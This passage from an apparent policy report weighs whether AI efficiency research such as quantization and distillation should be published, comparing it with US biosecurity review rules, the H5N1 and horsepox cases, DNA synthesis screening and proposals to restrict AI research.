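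Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had suspected, without inside knowledge, that similar numbers were in the unredacted METR report. If he was right, Anthropic decided within a month that it could publish information it had previously hidden.

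IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He admitted that publishing this hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought lawmakers needed to know that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

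A loss curve shows competitors how well a company's training works, and a computation figure shows roughly how much it costs. Publishing them is a real concession, but it does not reveal the company's methods.

### Why compression methods appear openly

Efficiency research includes both reducing the cost of training and compressing models, for example through quantization. Leading companies closely guard their training methods, but new compression methods appear online every week, often with code. This difference has little to do with which kind of work is easier to misuse.

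Whether efficiency research gets published depends largely on who does it. University groups produced GPTQ and QLoRA, and academics build careers on published papers. Compression is cheap enough for them to study, since a student can download an 8-billion-weight model, quantize it and measure the result on one graphics card. Testing a new training method properly may take many expensive runs, because something that helps a small model may not help a large one. Companies that can afford those runs learn things that outsiders cannot easily rediscover, so their secrets stay valuable for longer.

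Training methods and compression methods also differ in commercial value. A method that cuts the computation needed for training by 20% lets a company do the equivalent of a 25% larger training run on the same chips (1 / 0.8 = 1.25) and sell a better model. Compressing a finished model makes it cheaper to serve but usually slightly worse. The saving still matters to a company with many customers, so companies also keep some of their inference methods secret.

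Developers of open-weight models have the opposite incentive. They want people to use their models, so they benefit when free software runs those models on cheap hardware. OpenAI has both incentives. It distributes gpt-oss in a compressed format that anyone can inspect, but does not explain how it trains GPT-6.

Keeping training methods secret while publishing compression methods is almost the reverse of what a policy aimed at unmonitored misuse would produce. A secret training method mainly helps a company that runs its models on its own servers, where it can monitor their use, while a published compression method can help anyone with a downloaded model. Guarding training methods makes more sense if the main danger is a race between leading developers. But laboratories would probably publish and withhold much the same research if they had not considered safety.

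### Cryptography

Companies can treat a result as too dangerous to publish even when it is unrelated to their products. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Cryptographic attacks are efficiency results in a fairly literal sense. In principle, a computer can find a 128-bit key by trying all 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38. That would take far too long, so the key is safe until somebody finds a method that needs far fewer steps. Publishing such a method lets everyone who can follow it attack with less computation.

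The companies said that the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

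Safety explains most of this secrecy. Neither company sells attacks on encryption, and both told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The reason for withholding the dates is less clear, and the companies did not give one. The dates might help an attacker very little but let competitors see how quickly the unreleased models are improving.

Secrecy on this scale has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly held by two companies and the officials they consult. The public warnings were also confusing. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant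 threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Outsiders who don't know which algorithms are affected cannot tell how consistent the two descriptions are.

Anthropic withholds only some of its work in this field. On 30 November it had published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found it does not break the US standards. Anthropic says the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. Both sets of results came from capable models studying cryptography, and the company withheld the results that affect systems people now rely on.

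Withholding works unusually well here because defenders can act without knowing the method. The new US encryption standards rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish switching their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Once most others have switched too, secrecy will protect much less, mainly old messages that someone recorded while they were still encrypted the old way. The Partnership on AI had noticed years earlier that AI researchers often lack this option because, unlike most software flaws, a new AI capability often has no owner who can fix it. Someone who invents a better compression method has no such owner to notify, and no replacement standard would make it safe to publish later.

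## How does biology handle research that could be misused?

In the United States, biologists who want federal money for certain dangerous experiments need permission first. AI research has no similar requirement. Officials have rewritten the biology rules several times, usually after a controversy, so the history of those rules shows what review can and cannot do.

### What the rules cover

Dual-use research of concern is a much narrower category than dual-use research. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) defines it as life sciences research that experts can reasonably expect to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This definition excludes most of biology,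 because turning an ordinary finding into a weapon would take much more work.

The 2024 policy required review if a project met three conditions: it involved a listed agent, such as Ebola virus or botulinum toxin; experts saw a non-trivial chance of one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, resists treatment or escapes diagnostic tests; and the institution or the funder judged that the project met the definition. A stricter category covered experiments that might give a pathogen enhanced pandemic potential or revive an extinct pathogen that had caused pandemics.

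The scientist leading a project assessed it first. A committee at the university checked the assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency reviewed the plan, ideally within 90 days, before awarding any money. For potential pandemic pathogens, a panel at the agency's parent department also had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel could recommend funding the project, rejecting it, or funding it only if the scientists changed some experiments.

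A funder could also ask scientists to redact their papers voluntarily, and could end the funding if nothing else reduced the risk enough. The guidance lists several options between publishing in full and not publishing: removing particular details, putting them behind access controls, sharing them with selected people, or waiting until an agreed condition makes the result less dangerous. Officials advised choosing among these options at the start of a project, which they thought would work better than waiting until publication.

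### H5N1: a review that came too late

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were studying whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced an altered virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

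Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December, in its first request of this kind, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

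The board could only advise. The editor of *Science* took the request seriously but wanted the government to create a system for giving the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need, and none existed. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work and later extended the pause to about a year. In February the participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They doubted that anybody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details selectively.

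The board reversed itself on 30 March after reading revised manuscripts. Its members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised text made clearer that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. Members had also heard that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

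The argument continued over whether to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes a federal funding pause in October 2014 to the H5N1 debate and several unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but no other agency set up a review process of its own.

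By the time the advisory board got involved, two laboratories had the viruses and a conference audience had heard Fouchier's main result. Redacting the papers would not have reduced the risk of a laboratory accident, which many critics feared more than terrorism. The government had also funded the research as unclassified work, so it had little legal power to restrict the papers. Before awarding the grants, it could have asked for a different experiment or funded other research.

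The late review led to a clearer public account of how dangerous the viruses were, and to the government's first policy on dual-use research of concern, issued on 29 March 2012. Nobody is known to have misused the published details, but this is only weak evidence that publishing was safe, because very few people have both the skill to use such details and the wish to cause a pandemic.

### Horsepox: a cheaper way to make a virus

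The H5N1 papers described more dangerous viruses, whereas biology's closest counterpart to an efficiency result is a cheaper way to make a known virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The poliovirus genome is only about 7,500 letters long, so for some years the method seemed unlikely to work for the largest viruses.

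In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had made a live horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company. The horsepox genome has about 212,000 letters, 28 times as many as poliovirus. The work reportedly cost about $100,000 and took around half a year. Scientists believe horsepox is extinct in nature, and it is not known to be a serious danger to people. But it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed about three in ten of those who caught it. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and most people born since then have no immunity.

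Evans and his sponsor, the drug company Tonix, wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also argued that someone was clearly going to synthesize a poxvirus and that governments needed to recognize this. The smallpox genome was already public, and anyone who had followed the field since 2002 could have predicted the result. On this view, officials could take the paper as a warning, and a determined attacker would learn little from it.

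Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk. Safer smallpox vaccines were already available or in development, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox. They also thought a working demonstration would help an attacker more than Evans acknowledged. An attacker who knows that a method works, roughly what it costs and which steps are difficult can avoid many failed attempts. A WHO summary of the work had noted that it required neither exceptional skill nor much time or money.

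*Science* and *Nature Communications* had turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The case also shows that one journal's caution achieves little if another journal will publish the same work.

The critics were probably right that the demonstration mattered. Many people can predict that a cheaper method will eventually work, but far fewer can make it work without instructions. The same is true of compression. In 2022 it was easy to guess that large language models would still work with their weights stored in 4 bits, but GPTQ gave people a practical way to compress them that far.

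American policy did not cover the horsepox work. Evans was in Canada, a private company paid for the research, and horsepox was not among the 15 agents then on the US list.

### From a list to a ban

The 2024 policy was supposed to fix some of these gaps by covering more agents and more kinds of experiment, but it never properly took effect. On 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He told agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime.

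The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It drops the list of agents and defines dangerous research by its results. It bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

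Research that might reach one of these outcomes can still get funding, but a new independent panel must first review it and recommend that the agency go ahead. A scientist whose project unexpectedly falls into this category must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to report can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern.

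The policy is much weaker on publication. Officials suggest that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research, but do not require it. This is reasonable if the main lesson of H5N1 is to intervene early, but it leaves nobody with a clear duty when a harmless-looking project produces a dangerous result.

An American team with federal money would find it harder to repeat the horsepox work now, because horsepox probably counts as an extinct agent under the policy. The government would decide whether to ban the project based on its expected consequences, which officials define to include information hazards, or harm from knowledge itself. The ban would not cover a private laboratory without federal funding, and extending it to everyone would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes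 place in the private sector. According to its report *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the 2025 order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding.

Scientists have criticised the change from a list to a general description of risk. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research generally. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, even though the 2024 list specifically excluded the bacterium that causes it. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is a poor fit for a policy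 meant to prevent catastrophes.

A list is easy to apply but leaves out anything its writers did not foresee, including horsepox. A description of outcomes covers new cases, but scientists have to guess how officials will interpret it.

### Where biology meets AI

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves people or institutions from countries of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. The 2024 guidance had at least encouraged scientists to voluntarily assess risky computer models and consider publishing them only in part. Most of the newer ideas about biology and AI have therefore come from scientists, non-profits and companies.

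One of these ideas is managed access, which means giving sensitive data, code or models only to vetted users. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by a team led by Microsoft researchers about the software that companies use to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The team used AI protein-design tools to write more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins. The new versions had different sequences but might still work, and the software missed many of them. (The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.)

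The researchers told the software's makers privately and helped them improve it before publishing. The improved software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work. *Science* published the findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who is asking, where they work and what they want to do, and it divides the material into tiers and requires a stronger justification for riskier material.

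This is essentially the system that the H5N1 advisory board needed in 2011 and did not have. It also suited the problem unusually well, because those who most needed the details were a small group of screening companies that could fix the flaw.

Developers of biological models have also tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 on DNA from across the tree of life, it excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model then performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. But other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people. So how well filtering works depends partly on whether outsiders can get the missing data, and most known viral genomes are already public.

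In February 2026, a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University addressed this problem in *Science* by proposing five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread or cause disease. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats the governance of biological data as part of preventing attacks, alongside rules for biological AI tools and the screening of DNA orders.

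The proposal has a real chance of working for data that do not exist yet, because producing them takes expensive experiments in laboratories that funders can identify. It can do little about data already online. It would also slow some research on vaccines and treatments, which often needs the same data.

### Screening the DNA

Someone with a dangerous design usually still has to get DNA from a supplier, so suppliers are a useful place to check. Companies began developing screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the stricter rules the White House issued on 5 November 2026. When they take full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of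 50 letters or more, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. These machines raise nearly the same problem as AI models on home computers, because the supplier no longer sees each order. The White House therefore requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and allows it to work offline only under limited conditions. No rule requires authorisation before a graphics card runs a model, and such a rule would be far harder to design. A screening system can compare a DNA sequence with known threats, whereas a graphics card does much the same arithmetic for a phishing email as for a school essay.

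The screening rules depend on federal money too, so a supplier that serves only private customers can ignore them. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend them to every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI back the idea in an open letter, as do leaders of DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

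### Three fields compared

The table compares American rules for biology with the practices of AI laboratories and efficiency researchers. The AI entries describe usual practice because neither kind of AI research has a binding publication policy.

| | Biology in the US | AI capability research | Efficiency research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An expected outcome, such as greater transmissibility; before 2026, also a listed agent | A company's own judgement about rivals and misuse | Submitting a paper to a conference |
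| **Reviewer** | The scientist, a university committee and an independent federal panel | Managers and colleagues at the company | The authors, through a checklist, and then peer reviewers |
| **Stage** | Before funding, then at least once a year | Usually before publication or release | After the work is finished, and often after the preprint is online |
| **Sanction** | Loss of grants and up to five years without federal funding | Whatever the employer decides | Rejection by the conference |
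| **Options short of full publication** | Redaction, delay, access for vetted people | Staged release, delay, access through an API, secret methods | Rarely used, except when a company keeps a method secret |
| **Known failures** | The H5N1 review came after the experiments; horsepox fell outside the rules | Two graduates copied GPT-2 within six months; outsiders cannot check a company's reasons | Nobody assesses the combined effect of many small improvements |

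AI researchers could copy some of biology's procedures fairly easily. A funder could ask about misuse before awarding a grant for compression research, and an organisation could hold sensitive code and share it only with vetted users, as the one in Geneva does. Deciding which projects should be subject to these procedures is harder.

Biologists can name the agents and outcomes they fear, even if they disagree about particular cases. Most biology has nothing to do with making a virus more transmissible, so a rule against doing so affects few biologists. The equivalent outcome in efficiency research would be something like "lets a capable model run on cheaper hardware". That is the purpose of the whole field, so a rule against it would cover nearly every paper.

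A narrower rule would have to refer to dangerous uses, and compression methods aren't tied to particular uses. GPTQ compresses the weights of a medical model the same way it compresses those of a model that can hack. The closest thing in AI to a listed pathogen is a specific model with dangerous skills, such as GLM-5.3. Testers can measure how well that model hacks, but they can't run the same test on a compression method.

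Biology also has physical bottlenecks that remain after a paper comes out. Suppliers can refuse to sell DNA, and growing a virus takes equipment, materials and practical skill that can't be learned fully from a paper. Running a compressed AI model takes only a suitable computer and a copy of the weights. Shops sell the computer without asking what it is for, and the weights of many capable models are free to download.

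## Would withholding efficiency results reduce misuse?

Withholding a single compression method would probably reduce misuse very little, because several groups tend to find similar methods at about the same time. Secrecy is easier to justify for some distillation results, because providers can act on them before the public learns of them. Keeping training methods secret for a few months would also achieve little, but doing so for years across the whole field could slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

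### Who gains from a publication

After the dispute over GPT-2, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) set out a framework for deciding whether to publish research that people could misuse. Publishing can help both attackers and defenders, so the framework compares how much each side gains.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have worked out the result themselves or learned it from one another. The same is true if they can't use it, perhaps because they lack the equipment or expertise. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mainly helps skilled people, code helps those who couldn't have written it, and weights help those who couldn't have paid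 for the training.

Defenders also gain only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. Beyond that, their gain depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on most of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks do badly, as became clear in 2003 when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

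They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. But they considered only security, not benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. Most benefits of efficiency research are of that kind, so publishing a method could be worthwhile even if it made misuse worse on balance.

### Applying the framework to three methods

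Few criminals could have invented a quantization method such as GPTQ, but they had a substitute in the first version of llama.cpp, which in March 2023 used plain rounding in small groups to run Meta's Llama models on a laptop. Using a quantized model also takes almost no skill, because volunteers post finished files. The paper mainly helps those volunteers, and everyone else benefits from their work. It reveals no flaw that defenders could patch, although they can also run the compressed models. By this test, a quantization paper slightly favours attackers if the models it compresses are more useful for attack than for defence, but the effect of any one paper is tiny when good alternatives exist.

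Distillation is different because the provider of a closed model can respond by changing its service for every customer at once. Researchers who find a way to recover a model's hidden reasoning should therefore tell the providers privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Secrecy beyond that point would mostly keep other providers from learning about the weakness, since the companies accused of copying American models employ strong researchers who would probably discover most extraction methods themselves. This procedure doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can change the copies people already have.

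A training-efficiency method mainly helps developers that can afford large training runs but haven't found the method themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. Frontier developers have seen efficiency improve by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have seen algorithms improve at a pace closer to that of hardware. A fraudster with one graphics card gets almost nothing directly from such a paper. The method is more likely to lead to misuse indirectly, when a medium-sized company uses it to train a better model and then publishes the weights.

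### The access and performance effects

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suits decisions about particular results. For the effect of steady progress, the formula from Pilz and colleagues, p = f_a(f_h(i)), is more useful. They adapted it from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who studied methods that learn more from the same data. If f(d) is the performance a developer gets from an amount of data d, a better method gives

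f_efficient(d) = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

With the same data, the developer now gets a result that previously required more. Since more data always improves performance in this model, that result is better than the old one (the performance effect), and the developer can match the old one with less data (the access effect). Pilz and colleagues replaced data with money, a fixed amount of which buys better performance each year as chips and algorithms improve.

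Here is an example with invented numbers. Let performance be

p = 10 · log₁₀(E · i)

where i is yearly spending in dollars and E is efficiency, which starts at 1 and rises tenfold a year. Suppose a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as hacking without human help, at a score of 100.

| Who trains the model | Spending | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 billion | 90 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
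| Medium-sized company | $10 million | 70 | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

The access effect is the fall in the price of a score of 100 from $1 billion in year 1 to $10,000 in year 6. The performance effect is the ten points everybody gains each year. The laboratory stays 50 points ahead of the individual and gains the dangerous ability five years earlier. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want leading developers to use this period to warn governments and build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

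### When staying ahead is not enough

The laboratory's lead is less reassuring if performance has a ceiling. Suppose scores above 110 make no practical difference. The laboratory reaches 110 in year 2 and gains nothing after that, so the individual catches up completely on reaching 110 in year 7. Phishing emails probably have a ceiling like this. Once an email reads exactly like one from a colleague, a better model can't make it much more convincing, and a defender with a better model may find nothing in the text to detect.

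Some harms also favour the attacker so strongly that having a better model doesn't protect the defender. In the example, suppose designing a dangerous virus takes a score of 100, but developing and distributing a vaccine in time takes 160. The individual reaches 100 in year 6, when the laboratory is at 150 and still a year away from 160. Pilz and colleagues worry about biology because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design.

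A third problem with the model is its assumption that people can use only what they train themselves. If the medium-sized company publishes its weights in year 3, the individual gets the dangerous ability three years early, provided they can run the company's AI model, which compression makes easier. Because of such releases, the real interval can be months instead of years.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also getting much cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good point about competition. Cheap, capable services give most people less reason to run their own models, and a defender can search more code for the same money. The argument is less relevant to people who want to avoid a provider's records, since a lower price doesn't make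 the service more private.

Tucker and colleagues also thought efficiency's net effect on misuse would depend on how quickly defences improved. They gave deepfakes as an example of a harm that high efficiency makes possible. A system that needed thousands of hours of video would threaten few people, but one recent system at the time needed only 32 frames.

In the model, secrecy delays other developers if it lasts long enough. If leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, so that everyone else gains only five points a year, the company reaches 100 in year 6 instead of year 3, and the individual in year 12 instead of year 6. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) supports the general pattern that secret advances could slow smaller developers considerably, but that those developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely. To double the wait, all the leaders would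 have to keep their best methods secret for years.

### Why restraint is hard in practice

Researchers often make the same advance at about the same time. Microsoft researchers posted ZeroQuant, a method for quantizing large language models, in June 2022. LLM.int8() followed in August, GPTQ in October and SmoothQuant in November. The methods differ, but within six months anyone who wanted to run a large model in less memory had several to choose from. If GPTQ had stayed secret, others would probably have published something nearly as good by the time capable open-weight models arrived in 2023.

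Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as an excuse to publish, because if every group reasons that another will publish anyway, the whole field publishes. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like everyone to make. That is the right question for a conference or funder that can set rules for many people, but it is less helpful to one research group whose competitors follow no such rule. If that group withheld its method, it would lose the credit for its work, and another group would still publish the method.

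Physicists once faced a similar problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts how Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers on nuclear fission around 1940, before the government imposed secrecy. Szilard had failed to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to do the same in 1939. Withholding the American finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor may have mattered a great deal, because German physicists got a misleading result and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

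The graphite result was unusually easy to keep secret because few laboratories could make the measurement and a war gave them a strong reason to cooperate. But a student can test a new quantization method on one graphics card, and too many students can do this for an informal agreement to hold. Most of their improvements are small, so a rule on withholding results would have to cover a large part of the field to make much difference.

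Withholding would also have to cover several countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), and Chinese researchers publish efficiency methods too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. China may therefore show restraint later, but an American rule adopted now would mainly restrict Americans.

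Withholding efficiency results would do immediate harm. Without quantization, someone who runs a 32-billion-weight model on one gaming card would need at least two more. Commercial services could keep using their own secret methods, and hobbyists and small companies would depend more on those services. Academics would have fewer results to publish and check. Safety researchers would lose a cheap way to study large models.

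Managed access could reduce these losses in some fields, but it suits compression poorly because volunteers can't build a secret method into free software without letting everyone read the code. Secrecy also makes laboratories harder to supervise. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publication helps hold laboratories accountable by showing outsiders some of their current projects.

### What a delay would buy

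A rough calculation shows how much time withholding a compression method might give defenders. If a method cuts the memory a model needs by a share s, and the memory needed for a given ability is already falling by a factor of r each year, then the method is worth

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(r)

years of ordinary progress. Suppose it saves 20%, roughly what a user would save by going from 4.5 bits per weight to 3.6 with no loss of ability. If r is 10, the rate at which Puri found that model sizes were falling, the method is worth about five weeks. If r is 3, it is worth about 11.

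If the inventors keep the method secret for six months and nobody else finds it, models that would have fitted on a gaming card during those months arrive up to five weeks later at the faster rate, or 11 at the slower one. The delay disappears when the secrecy ends, or sooner if someone else discovers the method. Even quantization as a whole, from 16 bits per weight to 4.5, lets models fit on the card only about seven months earlier at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

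A delay of five to 11 weeks could be enough to patch a software flaw that defenders already know about. It would be too short for changes that involve many organisations. The White House's DNA screening rules, for example, allow about 11 months between publication and full effect. The delay would also not hinder attackers who rent a server, since they don't need the model to fit on a gaming card.

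Delaying access to a model can give defenders more time than delaying publication of a method. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who had about five months with it before attackers could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities on some tests. Withholding one more compression paper would have added little or nothing to that advantage.

### The case for restricting research

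The most ambitious proposal for control comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a global halt. Their main concern is superintelligence rather than fraud or hacking, because they think AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility.

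Efficiency research would undermine those limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in about 4.2 years such a cluster could take just a week to produce a model as capable as the largest one the agreement originally allowed (3^4.2 ≈ 100). *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. Eventually consumer computers could become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor them even if governments could.

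Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A jump like that could make the agreement's limits obsolete with little warning.

They would therefore ban research that greatly reduces the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI or that significantly advances such AI towards superintelligence. They would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered computers. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

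This argument is strong if one accepts their view of the danger. A limit on computation alone weakens every year, and by the time a dangerous method appears it may be too late to recall it. Pilz and colleagues, whose case is much more moderate, also think governments may eventually need moratoria on specific research areas if defences prove inadequate.

The argument applies less well to compression. The draft agreement is mainly about developing more capable systems, although its notes also mention algorithms for inference. Officials would have to decide whether it covers a method that only shrinks an existing model. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using open weights that are already public, and they would limit only large-scale further training of those models. Their agreement could slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but people could still use today's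 models at home for fraud.

Enforcement would be difficult even for training research. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. They admit that a few people with common hardware might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

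Researchers disagree about whether limits on computation alone would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically, so governments would probably need legal restrictions as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports a more optimistic view of such limits, because if the biggest gains appear only at large scale, preventing large training runs would also prevent many of them. That finding also suggests that small clusters may become dangerous more slowly than a uniform threefold rate implies.

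A research ban would threaten free inquiry too. American law has precedents, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional when the information comes from a private citizen. Export rules also restricted encryption software until 1996. In a challenge to those rules that year, a federal court ruled that source code was speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. An ordinary paper about rounding the numbers in a model has a much clearer claim to protection than weights do.

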